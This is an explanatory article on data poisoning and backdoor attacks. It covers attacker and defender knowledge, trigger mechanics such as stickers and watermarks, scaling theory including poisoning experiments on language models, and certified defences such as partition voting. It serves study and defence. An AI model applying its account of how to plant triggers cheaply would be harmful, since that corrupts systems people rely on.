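# Data poisoning when neither attacker nor defender can see inside the model

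## What a training-time attack is, and what attacker and defender may know

A training-time attack interferes with a machine learning model before or during its training. Data poisoning is a form of this attack that works only through data. The attacker adds, alters, relabels or withholds training examples, and the victim then trains the model as usual.

Suppose a company wants its cars to read road signs. It takes 50,000 photographs of signs around a city, pays people to label the sign in each one, and trains a system on the results. Before the company takes the photographs, somebody sticks a small yellow square on some of the city's speed-limit signs. The labellers correctly mark these as speed limits, but if the photographs include enough of them, the system may learn that a yellow square means a speed limit. A year later the same person, who has never seen the company's software, puts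 a yellow square on a stop sign, which the system may then misread as a speed limit. Plain stickers may well fail, and experiments would have to show how many stickers the attack needs and of what kind. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against such attacks, gives stickers on stop signs as an example of what an attacker with almost no access can do.

The training set consists of the photographs and their labels, written as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each x is a photograph and each y its label. The model is a function that takes a photograph and returns a label. Its output depends on its parameters, a large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers step by step so that the model's outputs on the training set match the labels more closely. The company chooses the architecture (the layout of the function) and the hyperparameters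 (settings such as the size of each step). It also holds out some labelled photographs from training and uses them to test how often the model is right about photographs it was not trained on.

If the company takes its test photographs from the same drive round the city, the planted rule will not lower the model's score on the held-out test. Those photographs include a few speed-limit signs with yellow squares, which are correctly labelled and which the model classifies correctly. They include no stop signs with yellow squares, because none existed when the photographs were taken.

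In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input to a finished model, for instance with a printed pattern that makes the model take a stop sign for something else. Unlike poisoning, which introduces a mistake into the model, evasion exploits one that the model already makes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the stage at which the attacker acts as one of its main criteria for classifying attacks. The yellow square attack involves both stages, because the attacker has to reach the training data first and a live input later. Backdoor attacks, as the taxonomy calls this type, are the only attacks in the literature that require both kinds of access.

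Not every training-time attack is data poisoning. An attacker who can change the model's parameters directly, or the code of the training program, doesn't need to tamper with the training data. NIST calls changing the parameters directly "model poisoning".

### Where the data can go wrong, and to what end

The yellow squares entered the training data when it was collected. Their owner had no control over the labels, and a human checker would accept the label on every one of her photographs, which makes hers a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe another example in malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from anti-virus signatures or some other outside process. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the label, but they are more realistic wherever someone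 other than the attacker does the labelling.

An attacker who can change the labels, such as a dishonest labeller or a group of hostile volunteers, can leave the photographs untouched and label pictures of stop signs "speed limit". This is called label flipping. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for attacks that change both picture and label or fabricate whole examples, and it puts most backdoor attacks in that category. In the usual version, called dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to a picture and gives the picture the label she wants the pattern to produce.

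How the victim uses the data matters too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three settings. In training from scratch, the parameters start out random. In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a model that somebody else has trained and trains only the last part of it on the newly collected data. In the third setting, the victim hands the entire training to an outside firm that is itself the attacker and can do far more than add a few examples.

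Poison can be measured by count or by rate. If 100 of the company's 50,000 photographs show yellow squares, the poison count is 100 and the poison rate is 100/50,000, or 0.2%. If the company doubles its collection and the attacker does nothing, the rate halves but the count stays the same, so the choice of measure affects how safe a large training set looks. In the survey's table of attacks, a small amount of poison means anything up to 10% of the training set. For the sign company that could mean 5,000 photographs, which would require a lot of stickers for one person to place.

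Cinà and colleagues illustrate the attacker's possible goals with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs. An indiscriminate attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy, and her poison shifts the classifier's decision boundary until it misclassifies many stop signs. A targeted attacker wants the model to misread one chosen input, such as the stop sign outside a particular school, and to work normally on all others. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch like the yellow square, a faint image blended over the whole picture, or something with a natural meaning, such as sunglasses on a face.

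Other writers classify the same goals by what they damage. They call indiscriminate attacks "availability" attacks, because a sign reader that fails everywhere is useless, and they call targeted attacks and backdoors "integrity" attacks. The terms are not always used this way. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) follows an older scheme in which an integrity attack lets malicious items through and an availability attack gets harmless ones rejected. That scheme suits a spam filter but has no obvious meaning for road signs, where neither class is malicious.

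Some of these goals are much easier to notice than others. A general loss of accuracy shows up in the ordinary performance figures, so Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks usually detectable. A backdoor attacker tries to keep the attack from showing up there, so researchers report two numbers for a backdoor, both of which are high when it succeeds. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 stop signs carry a yellow square and the model classifies 180 of them as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%.

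### What the attacker may know

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a scheme from earlier work that splits a poisoner's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the victim uses, the learning algorithm, and the parameters.

Features are the quantities that the model receives as input. For photographs, these are usually just the pixels, so there is little to hide, but for email there is more. One public spam dataset, which Frederickson and colleagues used in their experiments, represents each message by 57 numbers: how often each of 48 words occurs, how often each of six characters occurs, and three measures of runs of capital letters. A spammer who does not know which 48 words the filter counts cannot tell which of her words will have any effect.

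The attacker cannot know the poisoned model's parameters when she places her data, because the model has not been trained yet. If she knows the data and the algorithm well enough, she can run the training herself and see roughly what model it produces. If the victim fine-tunes a publicly available model, the attacker can download the same model and already have most of the supposedly hidden one.

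The fifth thing an attacker may know is the defence. Frederickson and colleagues found that a standard poisoning method, which places each bad example where it does the most damage, puts those examples so far from the honest data that a very simple outlier detector catches them. They then added a penalty for standing out. To set it properly, the attacker would have to know which detector the victim runs, which they concede is very difficult or impossible to find out in practice. Their attacker therefore guesses the distance beyond which the defender will discard an example, and stays within it. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

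Unlike earlier work, Cinà and colleagues explicitly consider whether the attacker knows in advance which inputs she wants the model to get wrong. This can determine whether a targeted attack succeeds, because poison made for one photograph of a stop sign is not expected to work on another. An attacker who uses a yellow square as a trigger does not need this knowledge, because she adds the square to the input herself.

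### What people mean by "black-box"

Attackers are usually called white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing, and grey-box if they are somewhere in between. But "black-box" covers at least three quite different kinds of attacker.

Hong and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows none of the four parts. Frederickson and colleagues likewise speak of "zero knowledge". The person with the yellow squares is such an attacker. She has picked a sticker and put it where cameras will pass, and she can do nothing more to improve her chances. Flipping labels at random requires no more knowledge than she has. Vassilev and colleagues give label flipping as their example of a simple black-box attack on availability, but warn that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data.

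Now suppose a more diligent attacker photographs a few thousand signs, trains her own sign reader on them, and tries out stickers until she finds one that plants a reliable backdoor in it. Her sign reader is a stand-in, or surrogate, model, and she hopes for transfer, meaning that poison built on one model also works against another. Frederickson and colleagues would call her a grey-box attacker, because they count having similar data and a similar classifier as limited knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues agree, and name transfer as the most popular grey-box method for availability attacks. Cinà and colleagues instead class her as a black-box attacker in their survey, of a type they call "black-box transfer", although they note that such an attacker has partial knowledge of the data or the model. They also report that most poisoning attacks in so-called black-box settings are of this type.

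Another kind of attacker can send inputs to the victim's model and read the answers. Zhao and colleagues describe the black-box attacker mainly in this way, and say she also uses the answers to build a stand-in model. Under the NIST taxonomy, too, an attacker with query access can be black-box, provided that she has no other information about how the victim trains the model. Query access helps when the victim keeps retraining a model on fresh data, as spam filters do. It doesn't help against the first version of a sign reader, because there is no model to query when the stickers go up.

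A success rate from a "black-box" experiment means little unless we know which of these attackers achieved it. An attacker with a stand-in model can test stickers on it at home and discard a hundred bad ones, while an attacker with no such resources gets one try, on the street, and may wait a year for the result.

Abad and colleagues classify attackers by what they control as well as what they know. Their grey-box examples include an attacker who can inject malicious samples into part of the training data but has no control over the model or its training. On that reading, somebody who uploads altered photographs straight into the company's dataset is a grey-box attacker even if she knows nothing else, and the person with the stickers is a black-box attacker only because her influence is indirect. The NIST taxonomy treats knowledge separately from capabilities, of which it lists six: control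 of training data, control of the model, control of test inputs, control of source code, limits on the control of labels, and query access.

That separation seems better for poisoning, where every attacker controls some data by definition. A black-box attacker is one who cannot see the victim's parameters, architecture or training procedure, and who acts only through data that the victim may collect. One has to state separately each time whether she also has similar data, a stand-in model or query access.

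White-box studies have a purpose even where no real attacker could know so much. The survey and the NIST taxonomy both defend them as worst-case analyses, though how far practice should plan for the worst case is disputed. Frederickson and colleagues add that security that depends on an attacker's ignorance has a poor record. "White-box" does not always mean full knowledge, since in the paper by Hong and colleagues a white-box attacker need only know the four parts "at least partially".

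### What the defender may know

In the NIST taxonomy, the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe only attackers, and defences are grouped by method. Cinà and colleagues describe the defender by four kinds of access: the training data, including any poison; a separate set of clean, trustworthy examples; the training procedure; and the model's parameters. The sign company normally has three of these and can get the clean examples with some effort. A town that buys the finished sign reader for its buses may have none of the four.

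Abad and colleagues apply the box terms to both attacker and defender. In their black-box scenario "both the defender and the adversary have severely limited access and control". The attacker reaches the model only indirectly, through objects in the street or inputs to a public service. The defender can send inputs to the model and read the outputs, but cannot see or change its parameters or architecture. This definition fits the town and its buses well. The term is ambiguous, though, because a defence paper labelled black-box may be about a defender who cannot see the model, an attacker who cannot, or both.

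A defender who cannot see inside the model cannot use most of the known remedies. It cannot remove suspicious training examples without the training set, train more cautiously if training is over, or repair parameters it cannot access. It can still screen inputs as they arrive or look for signs of a backdoor in the model's answers. In all their scenarios, Abad and colleagues also assume that the defender holds a trusted set of benign examples that were not used in training, an assumption they call standard in the literature. The town would therefore need photographs of road signs that it has good reason to think nobody has tampered with, and it cannot check whether the supplier trained on them.

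A defender who can see inside the model may still not know whether the training data is poisoned, or which examples are. The sign company, for instance, sees every photograph and every parameter but knows neither of these things. Abad and colleagues define a white-box defender as one who has complete access to the training data but does not know whether anyone has corrupted it.

The company may also not know what kind of attack to look for. It could be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, flipped labels, or poison aimed at a single sign outside a school. A method designed to find small patches can miss everything else. An attack-agnostic defence works without being told which attack, trigger or target to look for. Hong and colleagues argue for such a defence because defences fitted to known attacks invite an arms race, so they looked for traces that all poisoning leaves during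 training. The most ambitious version comes with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change while the attacker controls at most a stated number of examples.

A defender can lack one of these kinds of knowledge and still have another. If a friend of the attacker tells the town about the yellow squares, the town still cannot see the model's parameters or training photographs, but it can put a yellow square on a picture of a stop sign and check the model's output. The company has full access, but without the tip it may find the attack much harder to detect.

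Some everyday combinations of what the two sides can see, with the defender in each case ignorant of the attack:

| | Defender holds the training data and the model | Defender can only query the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows nothing about the model | Someone puts stickers on road signs, and a car company photographs them for its own sign reader. | A town buys that sign reader for its buses and can only show it pictures. |
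| Attacker has similar data and a stand-in model | A spammer tunes messages on a home-made filter, then sends them to a mail provider that retrains on incoming mail. | A small firm rents the provider's filter and sees only which messages get through. |
| Attacker knows the training data and the procedure | A volunteer alters entries in a public bird-photo collection, and the club that runs it trains a bird identifier with openly published code. | An employee of a software supplier relabels some training scans, and a clinic uses the resulting model through a web page. |

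## How corrupted examples change the correlations a model learns

A training set might contain 500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs, with a picture agency's watermark on 50 of each. Cats make up half of the watermarked photographs and half of the whole set, so the watermark is uncorrelated with the animal. An attacker wants the model to treat the watermark as a sign of a cat.

She can do this by changing labels. If she relabels 40 of the watermarked dogs as cats, she changes 4% of the set, and 90 of the 100 watermarked photographs are now labelled "cat". The effect depends on which photographs she picks. If a labeller flipped 40 labels at random, the mistakes would include about two watermarked dogs and two watermarked cats, and the watermark would still not predict the label.

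She can also create this correlation without any false labels, by choosing which photographs go into the set. Adding 400 genuine photographs of watermarked cats gives 450 watermarked cats and 50 watermarked dogs, which is again 90% cats, but the added photographs make up 29% of the enlarged set of 1,400. She can get almost the same result with far fewer photographs by keeping 44 of the watermarked dogs out of the original set, which leaves 50 watermarked cats and 6 watermarked dogs, or 89% cats.

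Some of these interventions are easier to spot than others. Anyone who looks at a relabelled photograph can see that it shows a dog. Each added cat photograph looks fine on its own, although a set with 900 cats and 500 dogs might make somebody ask where the cats came from. After the omission, every remaining photograph is genuine and correctly labelled, so there are no bad examples for a defence to remove.

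### The weight on the watermark

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that can learn from this set. Let w be 1 if a photograph has the watermark and 0 if it does not. The model computes

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + aw)),

where b is a baseline and a is the weight on the watermark. The sum b + aw is the logarithm of the odds, meaning the probability of "cat" divided by the probability of "dog". Training picks the a and b that minimise the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

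When the training loss is at its minimum, the predicted probability of "cat" in each group of photographs equals the share of "cat" labels in that group. Every version of the set has 450 unwatermarked photographs labelled "cat" and 450 labelled "dog", so the odds of "cat" without the watermark are 1 and b = ln 1 = 0. With the watermark, the odds in the original set are 50/50, so a = ln 1 = 0. Relabelling changes these odds to 90/10, and the addition changes them to 450/50. Both equal 9, so in either case a rises to ln 9, about 2.2.

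| | Watermarked photographs labelled cat / dog | Share labelled "cat" | Weight a | Watermarked dogs labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| 40 dogs relabelled | 90 / 10 | 90% | 2.2 | 40 of 50 |
| 400 cats added | 450 / 50 | 90% | 2.2 | 0 of 50 |
| 44 dogs left out | 50 / 6 | 89% | 2.1 | 0 of 6 |

The last column matters once the model can use the animal's shape as well as the watermark. Suppose shape alone separates cats from dogs perfectly. After the relabelling, 40 of the 50 watermarked dogs have the label "cat", and the model can fit those labels only by using the watermark or memorising individual photographs. After the addition or the omission, shape already accounts for every label, so the watermark is redundant. An attacker who keeps all labels true therefore depends on the model learning to use the watermark anyway, which helps explain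 why clean-label attacks typically take more examples.

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks learn the link between an irrelevant pattern and a class even when the link is rare in the training data. The researchers used standard sets of 60,000 small images, of handwritten digits or of clothing. They added a pattern to between 1 and 5,000 images that already belonged to one class, then trained networks on the result.

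### When no clean photograph has the watermark

Now suppose that none of the original 1,000 photographs has a watermark. The attacker adds k photographs of watermarked dogs and labels them "cat". Among watermarked photographs, the odds of the label "cat" are k to 0, so the best-fitting weight on the watermark is infinite, even if k is 1. Finite training can't reach an infinite weight, so the attack's effect depends on how far the weight moves before training stops.

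Suppose training goes through the photographs one at a time, ten times over, and takes a small step after each to reduce the loss on that photograph. With a step size of 0.1, a photograph labelled "cat" changes the weight a by 0.1 × w × (1 − p), where p is the model's current probability of "cat". Clean photographs have w = 0, so they never change a. Each poisoned photograph raises a, by 0.05 at first and by less as p approaches 1. If b stays at 0, ten poisoned photographs seen ten times each bring a to about 2.2. In the original set, reaching that value took 40 relabelled dog photographs, because other watermarked photographs were still labelled "dog".

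The same ten photographs would have the same effect among a million clean ones, although the poison rate would fall from 1% to 0.001%. In this example, the outcome depends only on the number of poisoned photographs. That fits the language-model experiments in a later section, where 250 documents were enough. This result depends on the training settings, however. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a larger clean set, the weights shrink more between one poisoned photograph and the next, so the rate matters again.

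This example is only an illustration and proves nothing about large networks. The model here has two parameters, one of which responds only to the watermark. In a large network, the same parameters respond to many features, so training on clean photographs also changes those that respond to the watermark.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some simpler models, namely linear models and networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Performance on the ordinary task hardly suffers, because the poison is one example among many. The basic result assumes that the training set includes the poisoned example. If the victim instead draws n examples at random from a pool in which a share k/n is poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one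 poisoned example is 1 − (1 − k/n)ⁿ. For large n, that is about 63% when k = 1 and 95% when k = 3.

### A small amount of any poison

Drawing from a partly poisoned pool is also the usual way to set up the general problem. Let P be the distribution of clean examples, Q the distribution of poisoned ones, and ε the probability that a training example comes from Q. The model then learns from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. When the attacker adds 400 cats, P is the original set, Q consists of watermarked cats, and ε is 400/1,400. (Relabelling and omission also take examples away from P, which changes the quantity g below but not the argument.)

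Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters, and L_P(θ) and L_Q(θ) for its average loss on clean and on poisoned examples. Training on the mixture minimises (1−ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ). The steps from here follow a theorem that Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026), and they need three more symbols:

- θ₀ is the parameter setting that training on clean data alone would reach. The gradient of the clean loss, ∇L_P, which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, is zero there.
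- g is ∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀), the slope that each unit of ε adds at θ₀. Since the second term is zero, g is just the slope of the loss on poisoned examples.
- H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_P at θ₀. It measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move.

At θ₀ the mixture's loss has slope εg, so θ₀ is no longer the minimum. Moving the parameters by a small amount δ changes the slope by about Hδ. The new minimum is where the two cancel, so εg + Hδ = 0, and therefore

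δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ converts a slope into the movement needed to cancel it.

To find the damage on clean test data, expand the clean test loss around θ₀. Its slope there is zero too, so the first term that survives is ½δᵀGδ, where G is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Substituting δ gives

increase in clean loss ≈ ½ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

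The parameters move in proportion to ε, and the clean loss rises in proportion to ε².

In the original watermark set, H and g are single numbers if a is the only weight being adjusted. Each watermarked photograph contributes p(1−p) = ¼ to the curvature, and one photograph in ten has a watermark, so H = 0.025. The slope for a watermarked cat is −(1−p) = −½, so the weight should move by about 20ε. If the attacker adds ten watermarked cats, ε is about 1% and the formula gives 0.20, while the exact answer is ln(60/50), or 0.18. For 400 cats, the formula gives 5.7 instead of 2.2, because the approximation holds only for small ε.

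The clean loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69, and rises by about 5ε², or 0.0005 for the ten cats. On the attacker's own examples the slope at θ₀ is not zero, so the loss falls at first order, by about 10ε or 0.1, which is about two hundred times the rise in the clean loss. At small poison rates, the model's behaviour on watermarked images therefore changes much faster than the overall performance figure that the victim is likely to check.

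H⁻¹ is largest in the directions that clean data barely constrain. If one clean photograph in a hundred had a watermark instead of one in ten, H would be 0.0025 and the weight would move by 200ε. If no clean photograph had a watermark, H would be zero and have no inverse, so the derivation would fail. This is the case in which the best-fitting weight was infinite.

Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions about the best direction for a trigger. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that, for a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off most. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) models the two classes as Gaussian clouds and finds that, for a squared loss, the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. In that Gaussian model, making the trigger stronger helps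 the attacker only up to a point.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the victim's data to find the best direction. With a stand-in model, an attacker can also search for the most effective poison by bilevel optimisation, which a later section explains. But an attacker who knows nothing about the model can still choose a mark that rarely appears in ordinary pictures, and according to this account, that achieves much of the effect.

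### A power law that the smooth theory excludes

Halder and colleagues have results from language models that don't fit the ε² rule. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned examples written as chat exchanges. In each example, the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was either random text or a French translation of an English document. For each poison rate, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and amount of training.

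They scored the poisoned and clean models on clean text by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, where lower is better. They measured damage as Δ, the poisoned model's perplexity divided by the clean model's, minus 1. The repeated character could have served as a trigger, but they did not measure whether a backdoor formed. They were interested in general quality and used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do.

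The damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number. A tenfold cut in the poison rate would reduce the damage a hundredfold if a were 2, but only about 32-fold if a were 1.5. Both C and a drifted during training, and both were higher for larger models when each model had used up its planned training budget.

The theorem behind the ε² rule does not allow such a fractional exponent. It assumes that the losses are analytic, meaning they equal a power series near θ₀, and that H has no completely flat directions. The damage is then also a power series in ε, with only whole-number powers. Real training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, where the clean loss still has a slope, so the damage also includes a term proportional to ε, but the exponent of that term is 1, which is still a whole number.

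A fitted exponent between 1 and 2 is weaker evidence against the smooth theory than it seems. If the damage is the sum of an ε term and an ε² term of similar size, its slope on a log-log plot rises gradually from 1 to 2. Over a modest range of poison rates, with some noise, that curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line with a slope in between.

Halder and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on heavy tails. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls only as a power of t, such as t^−q. With q = 2, one example in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100, so rare examples carry a real share of the signal. Suppose the learner cuts off everything beyond some level τ:

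- The cutoff loses some clean signal, which causes an error proportional to τ^−β. A heavier tail means a smaller β.
- The cutoff also limits the poison, whose influence is proportional to ετ^γ. Raising τ saves clean signal and lets in more poison.
- The two errors are of equal size when τ is proportional to ε^−1/(β+γ). Each is then proportional to ε^β/(β+γ), and the loss, which goes as the square of the error, is proportional to ε^2β/(β+γ).

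With β = 3 and γ = 1, the exponent is 1.5. The smooth theory fails here because the cutoff changes with ε. As the tail gets lighter, β grows and the exponent goes back to 2.

They prove a version of this for a regression model in which each example carries information about only one parameter. The exponent is 2 − 2/q when every parameter has ample data, and q/(q+2) when each has only a handful of clean examples. For q = 2 these are 1 and ½, and simulations agreed with both formulas. When clean examples are plentiful, each parameter receives a small amount of poison, diluted by the clean data. When they are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but a small share receive a poisoned example that their few clean examples cannot outweigh. A watermark that rarely appears in clean photographs is a similar case.

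Nobody applied such a cutoff to the language models, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has the same effect. Near the end of training, the model learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a direction with curvature λ in a further time T, so it learns steep directions quickly and very flat ones hardly at all. Stopping at T is therefore roughly equivalent to cutting off 1/λ at T. If 1/λ has a heavy tail, the remaining clean error falls as T^(−β) and the poison's influence grows as T^γ. Balancing these two effects as before gives the same exponent.

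This last step is a modelling hypothesis, which they present as a plausible mechanism that rests on several unvalidated assumptions. They checked the heavy tail on one model of about 168 million parameters. At the smallest curvatures they could resolve, the results looked like a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. β and γ depend on how the clean signal and the poison's influence are spread over the flat directions, which they assumed and did not measure.

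I think the assumption about time is the weakest part of the argument. The fractional exponent appears only if training stops near the moment of balance, which comes later as ε gets smaller. But the experiments compare different poison rates after the same amount of training, and at any fixed time the paper's approximate formula for the damage is again a sum of a term in ε and a term in ε². The paper assumes that the runs were close to the balance point but does not show it. It also warns that the law may not extend to very small poison rates, which matter most for an attacker who can place only a few documents.

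## What can be proved without knowing the attacker

A worst-case theorem fixes a budget, such as the number of training examples the attacker controls, and covers every attack within that budget. This suits a defender who knows nothing about the attacker, because the proof allows for one who knows the data, the training program and the defence, and so also holds for any attacker who knows less. However, the bounds are pessimistic, and the defender usually cannot check that the attacker stayed within the budget.

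### A limit on every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1980s. The learner asks for one example at a time, either positive (a speed-limit sign, say) or negative (any other sign). With probability β it gets whatever an adversary chooses, and otherwise it gets a genuine example. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the learner's internal state. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction ε of genuine positives and less than a fraction ε of genuine negatives.

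They prove that no learner can guarantee this unless

β < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. A company that wants fewer than 10% errors needs fewer than 9.1% bad examples, however much data and computing power it has. The theorem applies whenever the learner can't rule out two particular rules in advance, because the adversary can make those two rules look the same.

Suppose round signs are always speed limits and octagonal signs never are. Either square or triangular signs are also speed limits, and the company has to learn which. In country A, 90% of genuine speed-limit signs are round and 10% are square, while 90% of the other signs are octagonal and 10% are triangular. In country B, the square and triangular signs swap roles.

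Suppose a company asks for 1,100 speed-limit signs and the adversary supplies a share β = 1/11 of them. In country A, about 900 of the genuine signs are round and 100 are square, and the adversary supplies 100 triangular ones. In country B, about 900 of the genuine signs are round and 100 are triangular, and the adversary supplies 100 square ones. The company sees the same mixture in both countries. The adversary does the same with the negative examples. Whatever rule the company chooses, in at least one of the countries it gets 10% of the genuine positives or 10% of the genuine negatives wrong. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. In general, the two mixtures match when the adversary's share β equals the share of genuine examples with the rarer shape, (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a larger share can produce the same mixture by supplying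 genuine examples some of the time.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the threshold as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 17% for ε = 0.1, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives ε/(1 + ε). For small ε, both are roughly proportional to ε.

The learner needs many more examples as the corruption rate approaches the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that it needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between the limit and the actual corruption rate, and d measures how rich the class of possible rules is. Kearns and Li show that when the corruption rate is below ε/4, or 2.5% in the example, the learner only has to find a rule that disagrees with about as few of the training examples as possible. Finding that rule may take an impractical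 amount of computation.

Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had already shown that, for some classes of rules, learners can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. Learners that see only positive examples tolerate fewer malicious errors. For rules of the form "feature 3 and feature 7 but not feature 12", with n features to choose from, their limit is below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and ε = 0.1, that bound is one example in a thousand.

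These results all concern average error on genuine inputs. A backdoor barely affects that error, so the results offer no protection against one. The limit is also a worst case over all possible distributions of signs, and the signs in a real city may be much easier to learn.

### Splitting the data and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for each individual prediction, including predictions on inputs that contain a trigger. The method has three steps:

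1. **Hash.** A hash function turns each training example into a number, and the remainder after dividing by k decides which of k parts the example goes into. For images, they use the sum of the pixel values. The number must depend on that example alone, so that adding or removing one example never moves the others.
2. **Train.** The company trains k separate models, one on each part. The same part must always produce the same model, so the company sorts the examples first and fixes the random numbers that training uses.
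3. **Vote.** Each model classifies the new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the smaller index in the list of classes wins.

Suppose the company trains 250 models and runs them on a photograph of a stop sign. Of these, 150 classify it as "stop", 80 as "speed limit", and 20 as something else. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the 70-vote gap by two. After 34 such changes the vote is 116 to 114. After 35 it is tied at 115 each, and the class with the smaller index wins. The certificate is therefore 35 if "stop" has the smaller index and 34 if "speed limit" does.

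An altered example counts as one removal and one insertion, since the new version may be assigned to a different part. A certificate of 35 therefore covers only 17 altered photographs. If somebody's stickers end up in 100 of the company's photographs, they count as 200 changes, but with 250 models even a unanimous vote gives a certificate of at most 125.

The company can compute the certificate from the training set it already has, without knowing whether anybody has poisoned it. If the set contains up to 35 inserted examples, the company would have got the same prediction without them. That prediction may still be wrong, so Levine and Feizi count a test image as a success only if the prediction is both correct and certified.

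The certificate assumes that one bad example can make the model trained on it output anything the attacker likes. With 50,000 photographs and 250 models, each model trains on about 200 photographs, and one bad example among 200 will often fail to change the answer. A real attacker may therefore need far more than 36 examples. But keeping the hash function secret adds little protection, because an attacker who inserts 35 examples blindly still reaches about 33 different models on average.

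Levine and Feizi tested the method on German road signs in 43 classes, on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and on handwritten digits (MNIST). The last column gives the number of insertions or removals after which at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

| Data | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
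| Road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate but leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of a single model falls from 56% with 50 models to 23% with 1,000, and the models agree less often in their votes. Digits are easy enough that a model trained on about 20 of them still gets half of the test images right. The best result on road signs is 20 changes, or about 0.05% of the training set.

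Training takes less computing than you might expect for so many models, because each one sees so little data. The 50 road-sign models took about 2.6 minutes each on one graphics processor, or a little over two hours in total, and the company could train them in parallel. Classifying a new photograph takes more computing than it would with a single model, because the photograph has to go through all 50.

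The certificates are much larger if the company trusts its photographs and doubts only the labels. Every model can then use all the photographs, without their labels, to learn what road signs look like, and only the labels need to be split into parts. With 400 models, this version reached 95.8% accuracy on road signs and certified at least half of the test images against 176 flipped labels. It doesn't cover the yellow squares, which change the photographs and leave the labels correct.

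In bagging, a related approach, each model trains on a random sample of the data, and one example may appear in several samples. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues derived certificates for bagging at about the same time. These hold with high probability instead of with certainty, and Levine and Feizi report that they are smaller for the median image on both digits and CIFAR-10.

Later work has improved on the partition method with Finite Aggregation, presented in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), and Run-Off Election, cited in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Even so, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes the number of poisoned examples that defences can tolerate as quite limited, for example 0.1% of the training set.

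### Limiting the attacker's time

Wang and Feizi also doubt that it makes sense to assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples when anybody can easily post more online. They limit the attacker's time instead, and allow any number of examples. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

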